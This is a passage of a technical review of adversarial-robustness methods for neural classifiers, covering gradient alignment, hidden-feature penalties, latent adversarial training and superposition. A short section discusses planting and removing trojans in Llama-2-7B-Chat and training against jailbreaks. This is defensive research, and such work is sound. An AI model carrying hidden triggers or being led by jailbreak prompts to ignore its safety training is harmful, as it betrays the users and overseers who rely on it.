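The choice of norm also matters. The gradients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) both have an ℓ2 length of 1, but their ℓ1 norms are 1 and 2, so an ℓ∞ attacker gains twice as much from the second. Concentrating a gradient on edges could therefore reduce the damage from an ℓ∞ attack even if the gradient's ℓ2 length stayed the same.

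The experiments do not separate these effects. Ganz and colleagues and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues both point out that their alignment objectives do not penalise gradient size. Training may still reduce it, and neither paper reports how large the aligned networks' gradients are. Their results show that training for alignment can produce robustness, but not whether it does so by making gradients smaller relative to the differences between class scores.

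In the four Swin-B networks, edge alignment seems to matter less for robustness than gradient size. The network trained for alignment has the highest edge correlation for class scores, but its robust accuracy is much lower than that of the network trained for small gradients. The small-gradient network has the same edge correlations as the adversarially trained network, so edge correlations cannot explain the gap in robust accuracy between those two.

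Class gradients also only loosely reflect a network's behaviour. Adding the same function of the image to every class score changes all the class gradients but not the predicted probabilities. More generally, according to *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that one can alter an ordinary classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. The edge objective is especially vulnerable to this because its target is the same for every class, so a shared function could satisfy part of the objective without making the network more robust. That may be why the edge-aligned network has a correlation of 0.61 for class scores but only 0.39 for the loss, which a shared function cannot affect.

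Several recent papers build on the link between alignment and robustness. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), on attacks that reconstruct private training images, finds more recognisable structure in the gradients of more robust networks, and cites Ganz and colleagues for the reverse effect. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) adds an alignment term to adversarial training, so any robustness could come from either or both. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports a correlation in which more robust networks assign a concept to a lower-dimensional set of images, but there alignment means agreement between networks and people about what an image shows, not the direction of gradients.

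A direct test would compare networks with the same score differences and ℓ1 gradient norms but different alignment. If the better-aligned networks had higher accuracy under AutoAttack, alignment would be contributing robustness that a penalty on gradient size does not.

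## Penalties on the features of hidden layers

A gradient penalty treats the network as one function from pixels to loss. Other methods act on the features that the hidden layers compute. A feature here is the output of one unit or channel in a hidden layer, or a weighted sum of pixels that plays the same role. The effect of an attack has to pass through the hidden layers to change the network's answer, so a network whose hidden features barely change under attack ought to be hard to fool.

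The methods that stabilise features or pull them towards class representatives also train on attacked images, which produces robustness by itself. Only an ablation that trains the same network without the feature penalty can show what the penalty added. The methods that limit amplification, make features sparse or change their selectivity train only on clean images.

### Keeping features stable under attack

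Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training*, compared the value z of each hidden feature on a clean image with its value z* on the attacked version. They added the squared differences to the objective of adversarial training:

$$\alpha L(x)+(1-\alpha)L(x^*)+\sum_i\beta_i\sum_j\big(z_{ij}-z^*_{ij}\big)^2$$

Here x* is the attacked image, i indexes the layers, and j indexes the features in each layer. The weight α was 0.2, and larger values of β for later layers worked better.

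A network could lower the last term by shrinking all its features, which would reduce every difference without making the network more robust. Li, Chen and colleagues therefore measured the features after batch normalisation, which rescales each feature to a standard spread.

Training used one-step attacks to save computation, while testing also used PGD. PGD took 20 steps of 0.01 on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 12 steps of 1/255 on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

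| Training | MNIST, clean | One-step | PGD | CIFAR-10, clean | One-step | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.39 | 9.22 | 0.00 | 93.06 | 55.24 | 2.56 |
| Adversarial | 99.32 | 94.92 | 6.12 | 87.55 | 85.26 | 10.43 |
| Adversarial with stability penalty | 99.03 | 97.13 | 91.71 | 87.14 | 65.14 | 34.40 |

The middle row is the ablation, trained with the same α and attack budget. The penalty raised accuracy under PGD by 86 points on MNIST and 24 on CIFAR-10, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

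On CIFAR-10, the penalty may have improved accuracy under PGD mostly by repairing a defect of one-step training. Without the penalty, the network scored 85% under the one-step attack and 10% under PGD, the usual sign of the gradient masking that one-step training can cause. With the penalty, accuracy under the one-step attack fell by 20 points while accuracy under PGD rose. Li, Chen and colleagues expected better results from training on PGD attacks, but they didn't train such a network, so the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty adds anything to this stronger kind of adversarial training.

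### Pulling features towards class representatives

The stability penalty asks a feature to stay where it is. Lee and Ro (2023), in *Robust Proxy*, also chose where it should be, by giving each class a representative set of feature values. (They call these representatives "robust proxies", an unrelated use of the word "proxy".)

The method starts with an adversarially trained network and estimates how much random noise each channel of its last convolutional layer can tolerate without changing the prediction. Channels that tolerate a lot of noise count as robust. For each class, the method then searches for one small pattern of pixel changes that, when added to training images of that class, keeps the prediction correct and makes the loss less sensitive to the non-robust channels. The representative for dogs is the set of features the network computes from a randomly chosen dog photograph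 with the "dog" pattern added.

As a check, they added the patterns to test images and attacked the results. Accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 rose from 46.5% to 69.2%. This is not a defence, because choosing the pattern requires knowing the correct class. It is also weak evidence that the resulting features are robust in any special way, since the patterns visibly contain content from their class, and adding dog-like content to an image of a dog makes it harder for an attack to change the predicted class.

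The next step is to fine-tune the network with an extra loss. In simplified form, the objective is

$$L_{\text{AT}}+\overline{d(z,p_{\text{own}})}-\overline{d(z,p_{\text{other}})}$$

where L_AT is the loss from adversarial training, z is an image's features, p is a class representative, and d is a distance based on the angle between the two. The bars denote averages. The loss pulls each image towards the representative of its own class and pushes it away from the others. Lee and Ro recomputed the representatives every five epochs.

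They combined this with four existing forms of adversarial training. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent for a ResNet-18, with AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Adversarial training | Clean, alone | Clean, with representatives | AutoAttack, alone | AutoAttack, with representatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.8 | 84.5 | 47.0 | 48.9 |
| TRADES | 83.0 | 84.0 | 47.0 | 49.8 |
| MART | 82.3 | 84.0 | 47.2 | 49.9 |
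| HELP | 84.0 | 85.0 | 48.6 | 51.2 |

The gains of two to three points are consistent, and clean accuracy rises too. Nearly all of the robustness comes from adversarial training, however.

A second ablation kept the pull and push but used the features of ordinary images as representatives. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.0%, the same as for PGD training alone, so neither the extra training nor the shape of the loss explains the gain. Using averages of the robust features as representatives gave only 47.1%. This result is hard to reconcile with Lee and Ro's preferred explanation, because an average of robust features should still be fairly robust. They suggest that averaging produces a different kind of representation.

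They also tested their networks with an attack that makes the non-robust channels as influential as possible. With a budget of 0.03, adding the representatives to PGD training still raised accuracy from 20.1% to 23.2%. But the network trained with PGD alone kept 47.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at almost the same nominal budget. Either AutoAttack is a very poor test of ordinary adversarial training, which other evidence contradicts, or the two budgets are not measured in the same way.

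### Limiting how much the layers can amplify

A trainer can limit how much any small change to the input could grow as it passes through the network, without using attacked images. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, which can stretch a change by at most its largest singular value, σ_max(W). Two layers whose largest singular values are 3 and 2 can together stretch a change at most sixfold, provided the activation functions between them don't stretch it.

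Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, penalised these values in every layer except the last:

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\sigma_{\max}^2\big(W^{(l)}\big)$$

They left out the last layer because they were interested in pretraining, where one person trains the hidden layers and another later adds a new output layer for a different task.

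The penalty comes from a lower bound on the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the answer from the correct class c to a wrong class k:

$$\Delta_x\ge\frac{s_c(x)-s_k(x)}{\|w_c-w_k\|_2\;\max_{x'}\|\nabla\Phi(x')\|_2}$$

The numerator is the gap between the two class scores. In the denominator, w_c and w_k are the output weights for the two classes, Φ is the map from the image to the last hidden layer, and the maximum runs over all images x′ within a chosen distance of x. Computing that maximum would take too long, so Yang and colleagues replaced it with the gradient at x, bounded the gradient by a product of singular values, and then penalised a sum instead of the product. Each step reduces the computation needed for training but makes the penalty less closely related to the true distance.

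The networks were tested with Tangent Attack, which uses only a network's output labels to search for the nearest failure, meaning an image that changes the label. The CIFAR-10 tests used 1,000 test images and ResNet-18s trained from ten random starts. At each of 15 distances, the penalty on hidden layers gave the highest share of images whose nearest known failure was farther away than that distance, but it was only slightly ahead of an older penalty that includes the last layer. Most of the improvement came from images that had been very close to the decision boundary.

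The clearest gain came from transfer learning, when a ResNet-50 was pretrained on ImageNet with the penalty and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 without any penalty. Compared with ordinary pretraining, the average distance to a failure grew substantially, and clean accuracy fell by about 0.2 points from around 96%. Adding a penalty during fine-tuning usually reduced robustness. The benefit was small with self-supervised pretraining.

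An attack that uses only predicted labels can miss nearby failures that a gradient-based attack would find, so these distances are upper bounds. The comparison also doesn't include an adversarially trained network. It shows that the penalty works better than no penalty against one attack, but not how well it works against PGD or AutoAttack.

### How later layers can undo stability

The lower bound also shows why a stable hidden layer doesn't guarantee a stable answer. Suppose training halves every feature in the last hidden layer and doubles the output weights. The sensitivity of the features, ‖∇Φ‖, falls by half, so the hidden layer looks twice as stable. But ‖w_c − w_k‖ doubles and every class score stays the same, so exactly the same attacks succeed.

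Batch normalisation prevents this in the layers it rescales, but networks can amplify changes in other ways. Suppose an attack moves a layer's features by 0.1, and each of the next two layers can amplify a change fivefold. The scores can then move by 0.1 × 5 × 5 = 2.5, enough to overturn a lead of 2. If a penalty halves the feature movement to 0.05 but the later layers' total amplification doubles to 50-fold, the scores can still move by 2.5. Li, Chen and colleagues found that small distortions in the early layers of their networks grew larger in later layers.

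An attack can also do serious damage while causing little average distortion. In a layer of 1,000 features, changing a single feature by 2 causes an average squared distortion of 0.004, while changing every feature by 0.1 causes 0.01. Yet the first attack may do far more damage if the next layer relies on that one feature, because the many small changes in the second can cancel out.

Yang and colleagues observed a shift of this kind in a toy problem with four data points and eight hidden units. Their penalty kept the norm of the hidden layer's weights down, while the norm of the output layer's weights grew. When they penalised both layers equally, the opposite happened, and the penalty failed to control the norm of the hidden layer's weights. The growth in the output layer did not cancel the benefit of their penalty in this case, since the decision boundary still ended up further from the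 data, but the penalty does not guarantee that outcome.

### Sparse features with certificates

If each feature depends on only a few pixels, an attacker who may change every pixel slightly gets less leverage over it. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, tested this with principal component analysis. The standard method replaces an image by its position along the r directions in which the training images vary most, and each direction usually mixes all the pixels. The sparse version limits the total size of the weights:

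$$\max_W\ \operatorname{trace}(WSW^\top)\quad\text{with}\quad\|W_j\|_2=1\ \text{for each row},\quad\|W\|_1\le\alpha$$

Here S describes how the pixels vary together, and each row of W is one component. A small α forces most weights to zero. For MNIST, Steunou and colleagues kept about 5% of the weights.

If a linear classifier with weights u reads these features, the whole system is linear, and the exact distance to the decision boundary follows from the dual norm as before. Under an ℓ∞ attack, an image with score margin m(x) is provably safe up to a budget of

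$$\frac{m(x)}{\|W^\top u\|_1}$$

A component of unit length spread evenly over all 784 pixels of a digit has an ℓ1 norm of √784 = 28. If it is spread evenly over only 39 pixels, or 5% of them, its ℓ1 norm is √39, about 6.2. With the same margin, the sparse component tolerates an ℓ∞ budget about 4.5 times as large.

Steunou and colleagues make the same argument for ℓ2 attacks, but it is much weaker there. Both components in the example have an ℓ2 norm of 1. More generally, the ordinary components are at right angles to one another, so together they never increase the ℓ2 norm of a change. Sparse components of unit length can't improve on that and may increase the norm.

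In their experiments, a small neural network with two hidden layers follows the components, so the exact certificates don't apply. They can only multiply a bound on the components by a bound on the later layers, which brings back the problem of amplification. They trained on clean images and tested against one-step attacks, 40-step PGD, PGD with momentum, and Square Attack.

On MNIST, a one-step ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.1 reduced the accuracy of the classifier with ordinary components to below 80%, while the classifier with sparse components stayed above 95%. At a budget of 0.2, the sparse-component classifier still scored around 70%, while the other scored close to chance. The advantage was even clearer under the iterative attacks. It also appeared on a simplified CIFAR-10 task, distinguishing greyscale images of aeroplanes and frogs, though it was slight under Square Attack. Sparse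 components also helped against ℓ2 attacks, though less, which the theory does not explain.

The sparse classifiers were more robust than the same classifiers with ordinary components, but that is a weak standard. The certified digit network that Croce and Hein tested provably keeps a higher accuracy at a budget of 0.3 than the sparse classifier has at 0.2.

### Class selectivity under attack and under corruption

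Features can also be sparse in what they respond to. A unit might fire for cats alone, or about equally for every class. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, measured this with an index:

$$SI=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where μ_max is the unit's average activity for its favourite class and μ_rest its average over the others. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. They subtracted α times the network's average index from the training loss, so a positive α makes units more selective and a negative α makes them less so. All training was on clean images.

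The networks were tested against ordinary corruption, which degrades images without regard to the network, for example by changing their brightness, and against adversarial attack, with a one-step method and with PGD. The two tests gave opposite results for a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet.

Less selective networks were more accurate on corrupted inputs. Average accuracy over 15 kinds of corruption at five severities rose from 13.5% with no penalty to 17% at α = −2, and accuracy improved for all 15 kinds. Strongly encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy.

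Selectivity somewhat reduces clean accuracy, so more selective networks were less accurate under very small adversarial perturbations. Under larger perturbations, the more selective a network was, the more accurate it was. The same pattern held for a larger ResNet-50 and mostly held for a small CIFAR-10 network. Conversely, training on PGD attacks made units more selective.

Leavitt and Morcos found that less selective networks had larger Jacobians, so a small input change in the right direction changed their outputs more. The units in these networks were also more alike in how easily an image change could affect them. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that this creates a larger attack surface, while spreading information over many units dilutes the effect of an untargeted corruption.

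The evidence on attacks is weaker than the evidence on corruption. PGD had a budget of 16/255 but changed each pixel by only 0.0001 per step, so it would need about 630 steps to use the full budget if pixel values run from 0 to 1. An earlier workshop version, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020), used 25 steps in one analysis, which can change a pixel by at most 0.64/255. The one-step attack covered larger budgets, but masked gradients can make it fail. Leavitt and Morcos checked for masking and concluded that it did not fully explain the result, so it may explain part of it. They did not use AutoAttack, which came out the same year.

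### Features with a single meaning

The contrast between corruption and attack matters for the claim in *Beyond Interpretability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) that monosemantic features make networks more robust. A feature is monosemantic if it responds to one recognisable thing and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. A popular theory attributes polysemanticity to superposition.

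They pretrained an image network without labels, froze it, and trained a linear classifier on its features. They obtained monosemantic features in two ways. One method allowed only zero or positive feature values during pretraining, which leaves most of them at zero for any one image. The other passed the finished features through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites them as a few active features from a large dictionary. Then they replaced many of the training labels with wrong ones. The table gives accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet, in per cent.

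| Features | Correct labels | 90% label noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8 | 34.4 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 66.2 | 45.9 |
| Non-negative pretraining | 66.7 | 48.1 |

The gain of up to 13.7 points is large, and there is almost no loss when the labels are correct. Monosemantic features also did better when Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the test images or changed their style, and when they fine-tuned the network on few examples. With a tenth of the training data, the gain was 3.9 points.

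They also fine-tuned a language model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, on a sentiment task. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its average score for harmful output from 4.83 to 7.90, while fine-tuning with sparse updates lowered it to 3.53. On a second dataset, the two methods gave nearly equal scores, 6.12 and 6.04.

None of these tests involves an attacker. A classifier withstands wrong labels in its training data by not fitting every example. Random noise changes the test image, but its effects mostly cancel, as in the toy linear classifier, whereas an attacker chooses changes whose effects add up. Leavitt and Morcos's experiments show that a change to the features can improve robustness to untargeted damage and reduce robustness to attack, so the results from *Beyond Interpretability* can't replace a test with PGD or AutoAttack.

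The paper's theory has the same scope. It compares a feature that records one quantity, x₁, with one that mixes two, x₁ − x₂. The mixed feature separates two classes better when the labels are correct, but the first does at least as well when a quarter or more of the labels are wrong.

### Attacking the hidden layer during training

A stability penalty restrains the layers that come before a feature. Latent adversarial training works on the layers after it, by attacking the hidden activations directly and training the network to answer correctly anyway. If f computes the hidden activations and g turns them into an answer, the objective is

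$$\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Latent adversarial training differs from ordinary adversarial training only in that δ is added to the output of f instead of its input. A real attacker outside the system couldn't do this, because they can't change a network's activations directly. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, use these attacks as a stand-in for failures that developers haven't thought of. Hidden layers represent an image in more abstract terms than pixels do, so an attack there may trigger a failure that a search through images would miss.

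No real input could produce some of the perturbed activations, so some of the training may be wasted. A network could also make a fixed perturbation less effective just by using larger activations. Stability penalties have the opposite problem, since a network could lower them by shrinking its activations. Casper and colleagues tried measuring the perturbation relative to each unit's usual range and found no clear difference in the results.

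Researchers used latent adversarial training to fine-tune a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for one epoch, perturbing the activations just after its main convolutional blocks. They compared it with other networks under 18 attacks that had not been used in training any of the networks. They left out the one-step attack and PGD because ordinary adversarial training prepares a network for those. Across the perturbation sizes they tried, the best trade-offs between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack all came from latent adversarial training.

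The increase in area under the trade-off curve was 68% larger with latent training than with ordinary adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training left most of the saved networks more vulnerable to the 18 attacks than before. Casper and colleagues also planted trojans, hidden triggers that make a network give a chosen wrong answer. Latent training was 68% better than ordinary adversarial training at removing triggers that were patches on the image, but only 1.5% better at removing triggers made of natural objects.

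Part of this advantage may come from tuning. They chose which layer to perturb by trying several and comparing clean and robust performance, a choice that ordinary adversarial training doesn't involve. They say that latent training is sensitive to the choice of layer and takes more effort to configure. They also don't report results on the usual ℓ∞ benchmark, although they cite earlier studies in which latent training improved resistance to ℓ∞ attacks.

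The results for language models were smaller and less consistent. For a classifier that detects descriptions of injury, tested on misleading passages written by people, latent training improved the trade-off by 1.1% more than adversarial training on the word embeddings, the vectors that a language model computes from its input text. Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained to forget undesirable text and planted trojans. Latent training was better at removing the trojans on one dataset and worse on the other, although the trojans were the same. Every method, including latent training, entrenched a trojan instead of removing it under some settings.

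Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) presents a version of latent adversarial training aimed more directly at harmful output. It pairs each prompt with a harmless and a harmful reply, so training can target specific behaviours instead of raising the loss in general. Mixing in ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, or penalising departures from the original model on such data, made training more stable and reduced side effects.

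## Reducing the overlap between features

A hidden layer often represents more features than it has dimensions. The image network ResNet-18, for example, scores the 1,000 classes of ImageNet from a layer of 512 values, so it cannot have a separate value for each class. Some class directions must overlap, and an attacker might then change one feature by making small changes to many others. Less overlap is therefore another candidate proxy for robustness.

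Here a feature is a direction in a hidden layer. Most of the direct evidence comes from small synthetic networks, in which each direction stands for a known input quantity and researchers can calculate the overlap exactly.

### Superposition and interference

Suppose a layer represents feature i by a direction v_i of length 1, and a_i is the strength of that feature for the current input. The layer's activations h are the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its strength. A later layer can read feature j by projecting h onto v_j, which gives

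$$v_j^{\top}h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,\big(v_j^{\top}v_i\big)$$

The first term is the correct value. The second is interference, the contribution of other active features whose directions overlap with v_j. Interference disappears if all the directions are at right angles, but a layer with m dimensions has room for only m such directions. A layer that represents more than m features is in superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds to this definition the condition that some decoder can still recover each feature to within a stated tolerance.

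Superposition works when most features are inactive on any given input. For example, two features can share a single dimension if they point in opposite directions, which researchers call an antipodal arrangement. When the first has strength 0.8 and the second is inactive, the readouts are 0.8 and −0.8, and a ReLU corrects the second to 0. Errors occur only when both features are active.

Shi and colleagues distinguish superposition from polysemanticity. Rotating a set of perpendicular feature directions can make every unit polysemantic even though no two features overlap. Making units monosemantic and reducing the overlap between features are therefore different goals.

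### How overlap amplifies an attack

The following numbers are an illustration, not an experimental result. Let 100 features of length 1 spread evenly over 20 dimensions, and let W be the matrix whose columns are their directions. Even spreading means that WWᵀ is 100/20 = 5 times the identity matrix. If an attacker can change the 100 feature values by a vector δ with an ℓ2 length of at most ε, the largest possible change in the readout of feature j is

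$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}v_j^{\top}W\delta=\varepsilon\,\|W^{\top}v_j\|_2=\varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{100}{20}}\approx 2.24\,\varepsilon$$

If the features were perpendicular, the largest change would be ε, so the overlap makes the attack about 2.24 times as strong. Four fifths of the change comes from the other 99 features. Each overlaps with feature j by about 0.2, and the attacker changes each by only about 0.09ε, but all these changes move the readout in the same direction. Ordinary inputs activate few features at a time, so they rarely cause this much interference.

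The amplification depends on which norm limits the attacker. An ℓ∞ attacker, who can change every feature by up to ε, could move the same readout by up to 20.9ε, compared with ε for perpendicular features.

Spreading the features evenly also minimizes their average squared amplification. For any 100 directions of length 1 in 20 dimensions, the eigenvalues of WWᵀ add up to 100, and the sum of their squares is smallest when all 20 equal 5. The average squared amplification over the features therefore cannot fall below 5. A trainer can lower this limit only by widening the layer or removing features.

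### Changing superposition in toy models

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues proposed a link between superposition and adversarial examples. According to Shi and colleagues, the vulnerability of Elhage's toy networks more than tripled as superposition formed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended this experiment and also tested whether robustness affects superposition.

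Their network compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and is trained to reconstruct all 100 through a ReLU. To vary superposition, they trained 30 networks on data of different sparsity, ranging from every feature being active in every input to each being active a tenth of the time. Features interfere less when data are sparser, so the networks trained on sparser data learned to represent more of them.

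Gorton and Lewis measured superposition as the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of hidden dimensions. Each feature the network represents has a direction of length about 1, so the measure roughly counts features per dimension. In the toy model, the same weights compress and reconstruct the input, so the task fixes their scale. The measure wouldn't work in most networks, because multiplying a layer's weights by a constant can change the count without changing any decision.

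The attack could change the input by up to a tenth of the average input length. Vulnerability was the reconstruction error the attack caused, relative to a network without superposition. It generally rose with the number of features per dimension, but fell temporarily when the features formed antipodal pairs.

The main results use a weak attack that adds a little random noise and then takes a single gradient step. But Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with the attack that Elhage and colleagues used, which exploits the known weights directly. With this attack, superposition and vulnerability had a correlation of about 0.99, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the trend.

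Sparsity also changes the data and the number of features in the network, which is a more serious difficulty. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should, if anything, make a network look less vulnerable, because fewer ReLUs are active. But an attacker may benefit from having more features to manipulate, whatever the angles between them.

They then reversed the experiment by training the toy networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, this lowered both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In a pair of networks they examined closely, the average overlap was about twice as large without adversarial training. However, they trained and tested with the same one-step attack, so the measured gain in robustness may be too high.

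The adversarially trained networks were also more robust than their amount of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are less vulnerable to attack than others, even with the same number of features per dimension.

### Giving each class its own dimension

An attack on these networks increases an error but does not change a label. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) instead designed a classification task in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input contains evidence for k classes, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the input into m dimensions and then scores the classes. Stevinson and colleagues could recompute the correct label after an attack, so they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not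 the correct label.

For an ℓ2 attacker who wants to replace the correct class s with class t, the best perturbation is

$$\delta\propto W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s)$$

where W_e is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_t and w_s are the directions along which the network reads the evidence for the two classes. If every class has its own dimension, this perturbation changes only the evidence for s and t. The network then prefers t only when t really has more evidence. If the directions overlap, the perturbation also changes the evidence for other classes, which moves the network's scores for s and t without affecting which of the two has more evidence. With the 100 evenly spread features of the earlier illustration, it shifts the network's margin between the two classes five times as far as the true margin.

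A small example from Stevinson and colleagues shows why the number of features per dimension doesn't by itself determine how vulnerable a model is to attack. Three classes share two dimensions, with the first two at right angles. The third lies either halfway between them, at (1, 1)/√2, or at (1, −1)/√2. In the first arrangement, the best attack from class 1 to class 2 doesn't involve class 3, and a budget of ε moves the margin by 1.41ε. In the second, the best attack also uses class 3 and moves the margin by 2ε with the same budget.

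When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. In another experiment, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class to stay perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between the other classes then left the inputs for that class unchanged.

Other researchers replicated the experiments in 2026. The table gives robust accuracies in per cent under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.2.

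| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, original | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, original | 5 dimensions, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

Robust accuracy falls steadily in all four columns, although some figures differ by nearly 20 points. The replicators trained their networks for four times as many steps. They also ran PGD with random starting points and five restarts, after finding that the released code lacked settings described in the paper.

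Each column keeps the number of dimensions fixed and adds classes, which also makes the task harder. But the number of classes can't explain the whole decline. In the original results, a network with eight classes in two dimensions has a robust accuracy of 11.1%, while one with ten classes in five dimensions has 87.2%. The second network also has a wider layer and therefore more capacity, which weakens this comparison. Shi and colleagues make the same objection to the experiment with one dimension per class.

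### What the match between PGD and theory can show

Stevinson and colleagues also compared the perturbations found by PGD with those given by the formula. The cosine similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with about zero for random directions. In the replication, the similarity rounded to 1.00.

Most random directions don't fool the network, which makes them a weak baseline. The replicators therefore also selected random directions that did fool it. These had average similarities of 0.64, 0.43 and 0.21 for bottlenecks of 2, 10 and 30 dimensions. Any successful perturbation must push the input across a decision boundary, which already requires some agreement with the formula, but PGD perturbations agree with it much more closely.

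The close agreement between PGD and the formula isn't evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability, because the formula gives the best direction for any linear network of this kind, including one without overlap. When the replicators gave every class its own dimension, PGD still matched the formula but failed to change the answer. The fall in robust accuracy as classes crowd together is much better evidence.

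The formula helps explain why attacks transfer between networks. It depends on the angles between feature directions, so two networks with the same angles have the same best attacks, even if one is a rotated version of the other. Stevinson and colleagues varied how often features occurred together in the training data. When features were independent, each network learned its own arrangement of them, and 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a fixed order, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

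The replicators saw the same trend, but when dimensions were scarce, their networks sometimes used one direction to represent several features that occurred together.

### The features that adversarial training discards

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training makes a network discard its non-robust features, leaving fewer to fit into the layer. Elimadi used the same toy model as Gorton and Lewis and counted a feature as discarded if its direction was shorter than 0.01. Adversarially trained networks discarded more features than ordinary ones at all four sparsity levels tested. Elimadi chose those levels because the effect appeared consistently there, so the result may not hold more widely.

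In a second experiment, Elimadi decided in advance which features were robust, multiplying 30 robust features by 6.0 and 70 non-robust ones by 0.2. At every sparsity level, the adversarially trained network discarded exactly the 70 non-robust features. The ordinary network discarded none at the two highest levels.

Much of this result follows from the 30-to-1 difference in size between robust and non-robust features. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4. A non-robust feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attacker can erase or overwhelm it with a small part of the budget. The loss also squares each error, so failing to reconstruct a robust feature adds about 900 times as much to the loss as failing to reconstruct a non-robust one. For an adversarially trained network, representing the non-robust features can therefore reduce the loss only slightly but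 increase it a lot. The ordinary networks show that the size difference alone doesn't always make a network drop these features, but a ratio of two or three to one would be a much better test.

Elimadi also reports that discarded features interfere more than retained ones. The printed formula for interference doesn't measure this, because it uses WWᵀ, a 20 × 20 matrix that compares hidden units. Comparing features requires WᵀW, which is 100 × 100. The formula also adds positive and negative overlaps, so a feature with overlaps of 0.5 and −0.5 gets the same total as one with no overlap, although an attacker could exploit both overlaps. Even with a corrected formula, the direction of a discarded feature would mean little, because the feature's vector has almost zero length.

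If Elimadi's main idea is right, lower superposition could be a result of robustness rather than its cause. In the linear example from the beginning of the report, a classifier resists attack by ignoring its 100 weak features, and the angles between features don't matter. An adversarially trained network might become robust in the same way, with lower superposition as a side effect.

### Reconstruction error in trained networks

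The true features of a trained image network are unknown, so researchers can't calculate their overlap directly. They estimate it with sparse autoencoders, using the dictionary entries as stand-ins for the features.

Gorton and Lewis measured the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders trained on four ImageNet ResNet-18s, one ordinary and three adversarially trained at increasing ℓ2 budgets. Each autoencoder could use only 8, 16 or 32 active entries at a time. At each of these limits, the error was lower for more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, since overlapping features should be harder to separate, and they say they have no other hypothesis for the lower error.

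Another possible explanation is that robust networks use fewer features at once. Suppose all of a layer's features are perpendicular, and each image activates 10 of them. An autoencoder with 16 active entries can reconstruct the layer perfectly. If each image activates 30, the same autoencoder has to leave out 14, and its error rises. Neither layer has any superposition, yet they would score differently on the measure. Shi and colleagues also warn that Gorton and Lewis did not test for such confounds.

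Gorton and Lewis found a further hint of interference when they counted active dictionary entries. In the network's last stage, clean images activated 126 entries on average, images attacked with a one-step method activated 128, and images attacked with PGD activated 351. This is consistent with a strong attack working through many features at once, but it doesn't show that overlap made the attack possible.

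Some evidence also suggests that sparse autoencoders capture the changes an attack makes. Stevinson and colleagues selected images that a vision transformer classified correctly before an attack but incorrectly after it, then replaced one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction. At three of the four layers tested, accuracy on the attacked images rose only from zero to 1% or 2%, so the reconstruction preserved nearly all of the attack's effect. At the deepest layer tested, accuracy rose to 11%, but accuracy on clean images fell to 86%.

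### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measure how evenly a network spreads its activity over the dictionary. For each entry i, they calculate its share p_i of the total activation over many inputs. The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

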